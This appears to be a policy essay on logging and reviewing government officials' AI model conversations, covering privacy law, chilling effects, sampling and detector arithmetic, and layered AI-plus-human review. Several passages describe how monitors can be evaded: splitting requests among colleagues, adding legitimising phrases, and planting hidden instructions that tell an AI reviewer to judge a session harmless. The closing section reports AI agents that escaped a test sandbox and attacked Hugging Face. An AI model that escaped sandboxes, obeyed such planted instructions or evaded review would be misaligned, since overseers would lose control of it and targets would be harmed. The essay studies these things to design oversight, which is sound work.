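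US agencies strengthen their position by showing consent banners at login. The War Department's standard banner states that communications on the system are not private and that users consent to monitoring by using it. In *United States v. Long* (2006), the highest US military court held that a Marine could still expect some privacy in emails on a government server, partly because it read the banner of the time as notice of monitoring to run the network, not of searches for evidence of a crime. The department later adopted broader wording, though it exempts privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy from investigative searches. A chatbot is none of these, so an official who confides in one probably lacks that protection.

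European employers must do more to justify monitoring. A Romanian company monitored a Yahoo Messenger account that an employee, Bogdan Bărbulescu, had opened at its request to answer customers, and dismissed him for private use of company equipment. Romania's courts upheld the dismissal. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life and correspondence by eleven votes to six, according to the court's *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017).

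*Human Rights Court sets limits on right to monitor employees*, from the digital rights network EDRi, points out that the ruling does not forbid monitoring. National courts must check whether the employer warned staff beforehand, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. They must also consider the consequences for the employee and the safeguards. The availability of a less intrusive method, a question the American court set aside, could therefore decide a European case about blanket logging. Bărbulescu's employer was private, but the same right binds governments directly.

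The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data minimisation, which means that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. A ministry would have to justify each part of the log, which is easier for a model that can plan military operations than for a chatbot that helps with travel forms. It could not simply rely on a consent banner, because European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely refuse. A law requiring logging would be a better legal basis, but it would have to be proportionate.

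The European Convention on Human Rights covers national security work, which the GDPR does not, although the court in Strasbourg gives states wide latitude in such cases. If the official worked in Europe, the Convention would probably be her main protection.

### Citizens in the log

Officials also put other people's personal information into prompts. A benefits officer might paste in a claimant's medical letter and ask for a summary. The log then holds a second copy of the letter, possibly with different readers and a different deletion date. If the benefits office later corrects an error in the claimant's file, the log still contains the error.

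*Quon* leaves the claimant's position unclear. Three people who had exchanged messages with the sergeant also sued, and the Court did not decide whether they could expect privacy in what they sent to his work pager. They had chosen to write to him, whereas the claimant never wrote to the model and may not know that it processed her letter.

The US Privacy Act of 1974 gives people rights over records about them, but mainly where an agency retrieves those records by name or another personal identifier. If an agency looks up its logs only by the official's name, it may have few obligations under the Act to a claimant mentioned in them, even if it could search for her name. Under the GDPR, she can normally request the personal data a ministry holds about her, wherever it is stored. However, answering her request may require someone to search officials' conversations, which would reduce the officials'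 privacy.

### The questions nobody asks

Concerns about candour predate AI. In 1993 Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, told a congressional committee that its policy meetings could not work well if members feared that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon become public. Pennsylvania's exemption for internal deliberations rests on a similar concern.

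For some officials, a chatbot is the only place they can ask anything without looking stupid. If conversations are logged, other people might read them, so an official might not ask what a telephone exchange does or what would happen if the government did nothing. Worse, she might not ask whether her superior's order is lawful.

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. Penney's *Chilling Effects* examined views of 48 terrorism-related articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The data covered 81 million views over 32 months. Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the leaks and found an immediate drop of over 30% at the time of the leaks. Comparing monthly averages gives a drop of 19.5%, as Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reported.

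According to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), the averages are less reliable because the data covered only desktop views and readers were moving to phones. A similar study of Google searches found a fall of only 5%. Both studies concern members of the public who had just learned that someone might be watching. Civil servants have long known that their employer can monitor their computers, so a new log might change their behaviour less.

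*Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports a survey experiment in Kazakhstan that randomly reminded some of its 5,025 participants of government surveillance. The reminder made participants about three percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions, and the effect was concentrated among those who followed international media. If officials react similarly to logging, the best-informed might be the first to withhold their views, but people in an authoritarian state have more to fear than most civil servants do.

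Greenspan's own committee provides the best evidence about powerful officials. Its members knew that staff taped their meetings but believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993 they learned that transcripts had survived, and the Federal Reserve soon decided to publish transcripts after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compared the speech of 19 members over the eight years around the change. In the policy debate, members asked 29% fewer questions and made 16% fewer statements, but the statements were longer and contained more numbers. Less experienced members also became less likely to dissent than their senior colleagues.

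Some of the drop may come from editing, because the Federal Reserve began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, which avoids most of that problem. The study still doesn't isolate the effect of recording, because the meetings had been taped all along and the change was that members could expect outsiders to read their words. A sealed log might therefore have a smaller effect than these figures suggest.

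Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, ran the experiment closest to office work with AI. He hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's ratings would help decide who got more work. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could not see how often they did so, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when this was visible. They feared looking unsure of their own judgement, and this fear had some basis. When Almog later had workers rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

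Almog's evaluator saw only how often people followed the AI and how accurate they were. A government log would expose users' actual words, which might inhibit them more. Several of Song's interviewees said that on shared accounts they wrote more formally, deleted chats or moved private questions to other accounts. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes self-censorship that grew within two weeks, even in everyday talk, but it relies on the diary of a single researcher who spoke through a logged AI device.

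The effect runs in the same direction in all the studies, but none measures what officials stop asking an AI model when their conversations are logged. An agency could test at fairly low cost whether retention periods affect how much officials use the model, by randomly assigning different periods to offices and counting their prompts, which requires only metadata.

People who hold public power should expect a record of how they use it. The US Supreme Court made a similar point about Quon, saying that as a police officer he should have known his on-duty messages might come under legal scrutiny. Recording can also improve work. After 1993, less experienced members of Greenspan's committee cited more data when they discussed the economy, and the topics they discussed better predicted those their colleagues raised later. Hansen and colleagues concluded that better preparation mattered at least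 as much as conformity.

This reply is convincing for a minister who uses a restricted model to plan an operation, but less so for a junior clerk who wants to know what an acronym means. A duty to keep a record of the clerk's conversation also does not require letting her boss read it.

### A prize for spies

A spy could learn more from a ministry's AI log than from its files. Besides what the ministry knows, the log could reveal what worries its officials, what they can't work out and what they may do next. The official's transcript alone would give the spy a plan for taking over a city's networks.

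Large government archives have attracted thieves before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. In 2024 American authorities said that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. A foreign service can use such information to learn which of its agents are under suspicion, and it could use an AI facility's list of opened transcripts in the same way.

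Log entries that are harmless by themselves can also reveal a secret when read together. Suppose one clerk asks GenAI.mil to reword an order for 400 pairs of winter boots. Another asks for a polite notice cancelling a battalion's leave from 3 May, and a third asks for a table of fuel deliveries to a northern airfield. Nobody has typed a secret, but a reader with all three prompts could guess that a deployment is coming. Similarly, in 2018 researchers noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases.

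Thieves can now automate this work. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), software built on GPT-4 inferred an average of 86 attributes for each pseudonymous Reddit user, although fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed an explicit identifier. Some of the inferences may be wrong, but a spy can check the ones that look useful.

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an agency may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional connection. American officials call this classification by compilation. The connection must itself meet the standard for classification and must not already be revealed by the separate items, so a large volume of text is not enough on its own.

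Under the rule, an archive of GenAI.mil's tens of millions of prompts might be classified even though the platform itself is unclassified. The department would then have to keep the archive on a more secure network than the chatbot's, and only people with clearances could review it. An agency could also misuse the rule to refuse every request for its logs, since almost any large collection might reveal something when its contents are combined. To make the refusal credible, the agency should have to tell a judge, in private if necessary, which connection it wants to protect.

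### Sealed logs and split keys

A facility can encrypt every transcript when it stores it and allow access only for a specific reason. This would help the official considerably, because her superior could not browse her questions, including any about how to report him. But the only evidence that would justify opening a transcript may be inside it. If nobody else complains about the plan for the city's networks, that evidence could stay sealed until the telephones stop working. Sealing therefore weakens the log most as a defence against a seizure of power. Opening transcripts on request is also too slow to stop an agent that does harm within seconds. Software could scan the text before it is sealed, or produce summaries that hide individual conversations, but staff might then be almost as cautious as they would be without sealing.

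Employees might not trust that the logs will stay sealed. In the Kazakh experiment, a promise of privacy did not change what people were willing to answer. In *Quon*, an investigator removed Sergeant Quon's off-duty messages before reading the transcripts, but a lieutenant, the chief and Quon's supervisor had already read them. Someone should remove irrelevant passages before anyone in the employee's chain of command sees the text.

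Two-person access prevents anyone from opening a transcript alone. Cryptographers can enforce it by splitting the key with a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. The secret key is the height at which a straight line starts, and each keyholder gets the height at a later step. Suppose the key is 42 and the line rises by 7 per step. An inspector general gets the height at step one, 49, a court gets 56 at step two, and a legislative committee gets 63 at step three. Together, the inspector general and the court can work out that the line rises by 7 and subtract that from 49 to get 42. Either alone knows only one point, and infinitely many lines pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one keyholder's number gives no hint of the key.

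Any two of the three can open the official's transcript. If her minister controlled one of them, he would still have to win over a second to read it or to stop the others from opening it. Requiring two causes delay, which weakens the protection of secrets in particular, because security officers may have minutes to stop a leak and cannot wait for a judge and a committee.

### Watching the readers

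Of the 36 people whom Song and colleagues interviewed, 30 admitted reading other people's chats, often despite an agreement not to look. Reading often left no trace that could expose them. The study concerned family accounts rather than government archives, but people are curious about their colleagues too. Song and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people checked on a partner less when the partner could tell.

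A facility can record who opened an official's transcript, when, why and which passages they saw. This is easy to do, and there seems to be no good argument against it. But this log would show whom investigators suspect, so an insider under investigation who saw it could undermine the inquiry. A separate office should keep the log and tell the official that someone read her transcript only when doing so would no longer endanger the inquiry.

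### Masked names

Software can replace names with codes and store the key separately. Reviewers could then follow "user 7316" from session to session without knowing who she is. But codes make it harder to find misuse by insiders, because reviewers need to know each user's duties to recognise it. If the log gives the official's post as deputy head of planning, anyone with a staff directory can identify her, but if it leaves out her post, the reviewer can't tell whether her requests fit her job.

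The names on her timetable are easier to mask, because a reviewer needs to know that the legal office comes last but not who runs it. In a benefits case, the agency has to be able to restore the claimant's name, because otherwise the claimant could not use the log to challenge the decision.

### What to delete, and when

Tiered retention means keeping some parts of the log longer than others. The following periods are invented, but they show how an agency might divide the official's log.

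| Part of the log | Deleted after | What the agency then loses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the ordinary office chatbot | 30 days | Early signs of a plan that seemed unimportant |
| Prompts, answers, retrieved text and agent activity from the restricted model | 5 years | The content of the plan and the evidence for why the lawyers came last |
| Metadata and hashes | 20 years | Proof that the session took place and that a surviving copy is genuine |

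In *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) recommend sorting prompts, answers and logs into tiers by how an organisation uses the AI. Both are lawyers who advise companies, and they warn that keeping everything also creates risks. In a government facility, the tier should depend on the system rather than on a label the user chooses. Tiers still make malicious insiders harder to detect, because insiders may ask their first questions on the office chatbot.

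A fixed deletion date limits what a thief can take. If the agency deletes text after a year, a single theft exposes about a year of conversations instead of ten, provided that every copy is deleted, including any that a court or legislature holds. Staff also know that a foolish question can no longer embarrass them after that date. Deletion most weakens the use of logs to document the reasons for decisions, because a claimant or an auditor may ask for those reasons after the text has gone.

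The superior would know the deletion date as well, and could delay an inquiry until it passed. An inspector or a court therefore needs the power to suspend deletion, as the judge did in the case against OpenAI. They should be able to suspend deletion of the official's transcript as soon as somebody makes a credible complaint, without requiring proof of what the transcript contains.

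## Reviewing millions of conversations

When somebody complains about an official, an inspector knows whose transcript to open, but without a complaint, reviewers have to find it among millions of others. Governments have published little about how they review their staff's AI conversations. The best evidence comes from an AI company and from government archives of police body-camera footage and classified diplomatic cables.

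### The cost of storing and the cost of reading

GenAI.mil had reportedly received 57 million prompts by May 2026. If each prompt takes up 10 KB together with its answer and metadata, the whole archive would be about 570 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A government could give full copies to a court and a legislature and spend very little on disks.

If a person needs one minute to read an exchange and decide whether it is harmless, reviewing all 57 million would take 950,000 hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, one person would need about 530 years. The prompts arrived in a little over five months, so the department would have needed roughly 1,200 full-time readers to keep up.

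Even this estimate may be too low. A 10 KB text has about 1,700 English words, which take seven minutes to read at a normal speed of 240 words a minute. That raises the total to about 3,700 years, though many exchanges are probably only a few lines long. Neither estimate includes the documents that users uploaded, some of which a reader would have to open to understand the question.

Agents make the problem worse because nobody has to type each step. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil supported more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026. If an average agent session has 200 steps, each with 2 KB of reasoning and tool output, it contains 400 KB, and someone who reads 10 KB a minute needs 40 minutes to review it. At that rate, the 870,000 agent sessions reported by May would take another 580,000 hours, more than half the time needed for all 57 million prompts. The number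 of steps is a guess, but the volume isn't limited by how many prompts an official can type in a day, since she can leave twenty agents running overnight.

These figures are for a platform open to a whole department. A restricted model may have very few users. If 40 people each have 20 exchanges with it on 250 days a year, they produce 200,000 exchanges. Two full-time readers could review them all at one minute each, or 13 readers at seven minutes each. So a government could afford to have people read every ordinary conversation with the most dangerous systems. Finding readers with the right clearances would be harder, and the government would still need software to review the agents' work.

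### Random sampling

On a large platform, the simplest way to reduce the reading is to review a random sample of exchanges. If a fraction *p* of all exchanges is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no bad ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A reviewer who finds no bad exchanges in the sample can therefore be 95% confident that the bad fraction is below about 3/*n*.

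Suppose a reviewer reads 3,000 exchanges, which takes 50 hours at one minute each, and finds nothing bad. The share of bad exchanges is then probably below 0.1%. That helps her judge whether staff routinely paste medical letters into the chatbot, but it is almost no help in ruling out a plot, because 0.1% of 57 million exchanges is still 57,000.

Finding a rare conversation takes far more reading. If ten bad conversations, each a single exchange, are scattered through the log, a reviewer who reads a fraction *f* of it misses all ten with probability (1 − *f*)¹⁰. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, she has to read about 26% of the log. At GenAI.mil's scale, that is nearly 15 million exchanges and 137 years of work. If the plotter had only one incriminating conversation, the reviewer would have to read 95% of the log.

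Sampling is better at deterring petty misuse. A 1% sample takes about five years of work and has nearly a 10% chance of including one of the ten conversations. By the earlier arithmetic on deterrence, that is enough to deter a clerk from looking up a neighbour. The chance would have to be about 91% to deter the would-be usurper, so the reviewer would have to read 21% of the log, recognise the plot at first sight and get somebody to stop it in time.

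She could also pick users at random instead of exchanges and read everything they wrote. Reading the conversations of 1% of users takes about as much work as reading 1% of exchanges. The chance of catching a lone plotter drops from nearly 10% to 1%, but if she picks him, she sees all ten of his conversations in order. This is probably the better choice for misuse that is recognisable only as a sequence.

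The selection of conversations has to be unpredictable. The Los Angeles police required random reviews of camera footage from stops of gang suspects, but only where the officers had taken no enforcement action. According to the Los Angeles Times (2023), the police chief said that officers in one division had searched cars without justification because they thought nobody would review their footage. The department found out because a motorist complained. A ministry that exempted "routine planning" from its samples would give its staff a similar way to avoid review.

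### Automated flags

Software can scan every exchange and flag the suspicious ones. Two numbers measure its accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of bad exchanges it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flags.

Suppose one exchange in a million is bad, so that GenAI.mil's 57 million exchanges include 57 bad ones. A detector with 99% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch about 56 of them. It would also flag about 57,000 others by mistake, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

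How many alarms are real depends heavily on how common the misuse is. The same detector gives these results on 57 million exchanges:

| Share of exchanges that are bad | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 56 | 57,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,643 | 56,994 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 564,300 | 56,430 | 91% |

So a detector that works well for common offences, such as pasting personal data into a chatbot, may be nearly useless for coups.

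"Nearly useless" is a little unfair, though. At ten minutes per alarm, a person could check all 57,000 in 9,500 hours, or about five years of work instead of 530, and a large department can afford five extra employees. The bigger problems are that reviewers read tens of thousands of innocent conversations with suspicion, and that someone who has just dismissed 900 false alarms may also dismiss the true one.

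The operator can set a stricter threshold. If that lowered the false-positive rate to 0.01% and the sensitivity to 70%, the detector would raise 5,700 false alarms and 40 true ones, and it would miss 17 bad exchanges instead of one. That is clearly a good trade if the 17 are misdirected travel forms, but not if they are requests to help seize power.

The 99% sensitivity figure is also hard to measure. An operator needs many exchanges that it knows to be bad, and few governments have records of many real plots. The operator would have to write fictional examples, and a detector that recognises those may not recognise real plots.

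### A layered review

Operators can reduce false alarms by reviewing exchanges in several stages, each slower and more thorough than the last. The official's request shows what each stage adds.

1. **Rules.** Software checks for fixed patterns, such as a secrecy marking on an unclassified network or 400 files opened in a minute. Rules are cheap, and anyone can see why one fired, but a user who knows them can avoid them. The official's request breaks none.
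2. **Classifier.** A small model, trained on examples that people have labelled, gives every exchange a probability of being bad. These probabilities are most useful when they are calibrated, meaning that about six in ten exchanges with a score of 60% really are bad. Her question about which offices would have to know beforehand might score fairly high.
3. **AI reader.** A larger language model reads the whole session, her earlier sessions and a description of her duties. It writes a short assessment and quotes the passages behind it. At this stage the review could take into account that emergency planning is part of her job.
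4. **Human reviewer.** A person reads the original text, with names masked, and either closes the case or passes it on.
5. **Investigator.** Someone with legal powers learns who she is, obtains her superior's order and interviews them both. Only at this stage can anybody find out whether the order was lawful.

The following table continues the one-in-a-million example. It leaves out the rules, and the success rates are invented.

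| Stage | Exchanges that reach it | Bad ones among them | Share of bad ones it passes on | Share of harmless ones it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 57,000,000 | 57 | 99% | 0.1% |
| AI reader | 57,056 | 56 | 95% | 2% |
| Human reviewer | about 1,190 | 54 | 90% | 5% |
| Investigator | about 105 | 48 | | |

At 20 minutes each, one human reviewer could review the 1,190 cases in under three months, and almost half of the investigator's cases would be real. The process would miss nine real cases, because every stage misses some.

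The calculation also assumes that the AI reader does not share the classifier's mistakes. If officers at a war college write essays about historical coups, both might flag the essays as plots. The second stage would then pass on far more than 2% of the false alarms. Models from the same supplier, or trained on the same examples, are particularly likely to make the same mistakes.

The human reviewer has to read the original text because an AI reader's account of it can be wrong. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, describe a tool that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Its draft included a claim that someone had threatened a woman's life. An officer testing the tool on an old case caught the error and reported that the woman said on the recording that there had been "no threats or anything like that". A similar error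 about the official could start an investigation, or end one that should have continued.

### Clio and the view from above

A layered review looks for things that someone has thought to look for. Clustering tools instead sort a whole archive by topic, so that an analyst can notice something unexpected. In December 2024 Anthropic described a tool of this kind that it had used on conversations with its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explained how it works:

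1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. Other software turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the software groups the closest ones into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The tool arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

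To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. At that price, sorting 57 million would cost about $28,000, less than a year's salary for one reader.

The tool also found misuse that reviewers would have missed by reading conversations one at a time. Anthropic banned a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. It also used Clio to find topics on which its safety classifiers raised too many or too few alarms. A government could do the same with the war-college essays and adjust its detector.

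Clio would be much worse at finding the official. To protect privacy, it discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. She may be the only person in the country planning to take over that city's networks, so her conversations would not appear in the results. An operator could remove the threshold, but the summaries would then describe individual people, and the tool would lose much of its advantage over reading the transcripts. Current models would probably sort conversations more accurately than those of 2024, but they would not resolve the conflict between privacy and detection, because a small plot and a private matter can both involve very few conversations and accounts.

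Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final clusters from 5,000 real conversations. However, Anthropic was testing its own tool, Clio. A later paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), looks for ways around the protections in systems like Clio to extract private information from their output. A government should therefore treat the summaries as sensitive too.

### What happened to police footage

Police forces already record far more video than anyone can watch. New York's police record nearly five million body-camera videos a year. Researchers who worked with a court-appointed monitor wrote in Vital City that the monitor, even with "a herculean effort", can review only a couple of thousand of them, or about 0.04%. Anthony Tassone, a co-founder of Truleo, which sells software that reviews the footage, told MPR News that most departments review less than 1% of their videos (*Most police body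 camera footage goes unseen; AI is changing that*, 2023). Tassone has a commercial reason to stress how little they watch, but ProPublica likewise reported that most footage is stored and never seen.

Requiring reviews does not guarantee that they happen. New York City's police precincts are supposed to inspect some of their body-camera footage every month. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025) found that over half of these inspections were missing in the months it sampled. The police also could not find any footage for 36% of a sample of more than 12,000 incidents.

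#### Finding the stops that officers did not report

The best evidence on whether AI can direct human reviewers to the right recordings comes from the same city. New York officers must file a report whenever they stop someone who is not free to leave, but some officers label such stops as casual encounters and file nothing. The monitor filed a study (Denerstein, 2026) in which researchers from Stanford and two other universities tried to find these unreported stops. They transcribed the audio and trained models on encounters that retired judges and the monitor's staff had already classified.

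On balanced test sets, where guessing would be right half the time, the best model separated properly labelled stops from casual encounters with 91% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72.9% for unreported stops hidden among supposedly casual encounters. The second task is more like finding misuse, and the drop suggests how much harder detection gets when the people under review control the labels.

The researchers then simulated an audit of 1,156 recordings that the monitor's team had already checked. The team had found 216 unreported stops, or 18.7% of the recordings. If it had reviewed only the 300 recordings that the model scored highest, it would have found half of these stops, with a hit rate of 36.3%. This would have cut the number of recordings to review by three quarters but missed the other half of the stops. Some of the missed stops were probably impossible to recognise from words alone,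 for example if several officers silently surrounded a person.

The model roughly doubled the hit rate of random sampling. This is a real improvement, but it is far from enough to find a one-in-a-million conversation, because the hit rate would rise only to two in a million. Its most confident guesses were much better, but they covered very few of the stops. The language models in the study were small and did no better than simple statistics on words and phrases, so a current large model might improve on these results.

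The researchers also wanted the random audits to continue. A team that reviews only high-scoring recordings cannot tell how common unreported stops are overall, or whether they are becoming rarer. A facility that reviews AI logs has the same reason to keep reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges.

AI review was particularly good at finding patterns that no single video could reveal. In encounters that officers had labelled as casual, the model used the officers' language to estimate the probability that the encounter was a stop, and its estimate was 5 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic people than for others. The word "consent" appeared in only 12.7% of the searches that officers had documented as based on consent. The same group has analysed over 1.3 million videos from two large cities in California, according to its website, *AI for Research*, so the method can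 handle large volumes. An inspector general could use it to check whether one ministry's questions to a model were changing, without first having a suspect.

*Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026) compared another AI tool, TrustStat, with 66 human raters who judged how fairly police had treated people. TrustStat's median score was 89.49, and the medians for the three groups of raters ranged from 90.5 to 93. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the comparison covered only ten videos, so it could have missed a fairly large difference. The result is weak support for using such a tool to judge the roughly 200,000 videos that the Dallas police record each month.

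#### Whether review changes behaviour

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar offered no data on whether logging deters misuse. Police trials provide some data, though only on minor misconduct. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomised trials in large American police agencies. AI review of footage significantly reduced unprofessional conduct in the agency that was under a court-enforced reform agreement. In the other agency, which had no outside oversight, it instead increased highly professional conduct. This suggests that review discourages bad behaviour most when somebody outside the organisation cares about the results, although two agencies are too few to establish this.

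Police in Aurora, Colorado, used Truleo's software to review every minute of their footage. Profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months, The Denver Post reported, citing a summary by outside researchers. Aurora was also under a reform agreement, so this result may come from one of the two trials and not be separate evidence. The city had already let the $250,000 contract lapse. Seattle and Vallejo, California, cancelled their contracts after police unions objected, according to ProPublica. Civil servants' unions could also object to having AI conversations reviewed, as could ministers, who have more power than police unions.

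NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reports that the review software Truleo gave officers points for professionalism when they used more than 25 words to explain something. Some officers told researchers they were deliberately playing by its rules. That may not matter when the aim is politeness, because the public still gets an explanation. It matters a great deal if the software is meant to catch a plotter, who could add "for the annual exercise" to every prompt to make it look legitimate.

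Even good logs can go unread until a victim complains. Police in San Jose fired an officer who had used a licence-plate tracking system to locate a victim of domestic violence for a relative. The department examined the officer's searches only after the victim reported that her alleged abuser seemed to know where she was. *Police Misconduct Cases Expose Oversight Gaps* (STL.News, 2026) cites a Washington Post investigation that identified at least 69 officials accused, charged or convicted of misusing such systems. In at least 15 cases, someone outside the police noticed the misuse first. The people whose telephones the official plans to cut off have no such warning signs.

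### What happened to diplomatic cables

The US State Department has used AI to review a secret archive. American law requires it to review classified records after 25 years and release those that no longer need protection. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the reviews, wrote in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that his reviewers handle over 100,000 diplomatic cables a year and will have to handle more than 650,000 a year by 2030.

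*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the department trained a model on its reviewers' decisions about cables from the mid-1990s and applied it to cables from 1998. The model gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. The department releases cables that score below 0.10, keeps those above 0.90 secret, and has people review the rest.

The model took 20 minutes of computing to sort 121,536 cables, a job that would have taken the team a year. It marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for continued secrecy, and left 47,218 undecided. Reviewers then checked a random sample of about 2.5% of the decisions. After the department retrained the model with their corrections, the undecided share fell from 39% to 8%. People still looked at every cable the model marked for secrecy, every undecided one, and a sample of those it marked for release. They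 decided 20% of the cables themselves.

In the second round of checks, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of the model's decisions to release. That rate is high partly because about 98% of the cables were fit for release anyway. Releasing everything would have been wrong about 2% of the time, so the model avoided roughly three quarters of those errors. If the sample was representative, about 500 of the nearly 100,000 cables released on the model's decision contained something a reviewer would have withheld.

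Agreement was far lower on what to keep secret, where reviewers accepted only 58.1% of the 405 decisions they checked in the second round. The department concluded that the reviewers had misread the guidance and that the model was not at fault. The "accuracy" figures measure agreement with human reviewers, so a low figure does not show whether the model or the reviewers were wrong.

The department has kept the system. By June 2024 AI had reviewed 450,000 cables and reduced the volume for human reviewers by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). In 2026 Timothy Kootz, a senior official there, said that without AI the department "simply can't keep up" with a workload he expected to grow fivefold. He was speaking on a panel sponsored by a software vendor, as Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* (2026) disclosed.

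The threshold method would transfer well to AI logs, but the accuracy probably would not. Cables have a uniform format, and the department had years of past decisions to learn from. About one cable in 50 needed protection, whereas perhaps one conversation in a million shows serious misuse. People misusing an AI might also try to fool the model that reviews their conversations, which nobody writing a cable in 1998 was trying to do to a model in 2023.

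### Where reviewers fail

Reviewers get tired, and they get used to the machine being right. At a police conference in 2026, the lawyer Eric Atstupenas warned that officers may check the first few AI-written reports carefully, then stop reading closely after dozens that seem accurate (Police1, in *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*). He offered no data, but psychologists have found in experiments that people miss a target more often when it is rare, and coup plots are very rare. Airports address this problem by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. A facility could plant invented plots among the alarms, which would keep reviewers alert and measure how many they miss.

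Some misuse can't be detected in any single exchange. Suppose a plotter makes 20 requests, each twice as likely to come from a plotter as from an innocent official. One such request is weak evidence. But if the requests were independent, together they would multiply the odds that the official is a plotter by 2²⁰, or about a million, which would raise a one-in-a-million suspicion to about 50%.

One person's requests are not independent. An official with a lawful order to plan for an emergency will ask all 20 questions for the same innocent reason, so the twentieth adds little evidence of wrongdoing to the first. Software that multiplied the odds from each question would flag innocent emergency planners. Checking requests against each person's duties would clear most of them, but it would also clear a dishonest planner with the same job. A plotter can also divide the 20 questions among five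 colleagues, each of whom sees only a harmless part of the plan.

Conversations on specialist subjects need reviewers who know the subject. A request about switching equipment in a telephone exchange may be ordinary maintenance or preparation for sabotage, and a general reviewer can't tell which. The people who can tell are often the user's own colleagues, who may be loyal to her or work for the same superior. On a classified network, reviewers also need clearances, which narrows the choice further. An AI reviewer has much broader technical knowledge than any one person and could explain what a request would make possible, but the human reviewer would have to take much of the explanation on trust.

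That reliance creates weaknesses. A user could upload a document containing a hidden instruction that tells any AI reviewer to judge the session harmless. If the reviewer is a copy of the model under review, it may overlook the same dangers or share a secret loyalty. An operator can reduce these risks by using models from different suppliers and sending some sessions to people without any AI assessment. Reasoning traces may also become less useful to both AI and human reviewers. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of one of its models had become harder to monitor.

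Olga Russakovsky, whose team at Princeton studies body-camera video, expects AI to cut the time needed to review footage "by a hundredfold and more", Princeton Engineering reported. A hundredfold cut would leave 9,500 hours of reading for GenAI.mil's prompts, which a large department could easily manage. Her colleague Gonzalez Saez-Diez added that a model might detect a fight or a gun, but working out who is to blame is "a human problem, not a technical one". Software could likewise flag the official's transcript for review without establishing why her superior wanted the plan.

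## What logs showed in the AI incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents entered or attacked computer systems without permission. Four of these incidents, involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, offer some evidence of how useful logs are in practice. In at least three, the operator had saved transcripts of the agents' reasoning and tool calls, which investigators used to work out what had happened.

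The agents misbehaved while doing tasks that people had given them for ordinary reasons. The incidents therefore test logging as a defence against misbehaving AI, but they are weak evidence on whether logging would catch a dishonest official.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began as a routine OpenAI test of how well two models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, cut off from the internet and other agents. Instead, agents found one another, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

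Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who drew on the company's timeline. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its side, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its logs let it trace the intruder's steps but did not immediately identify the intruder.

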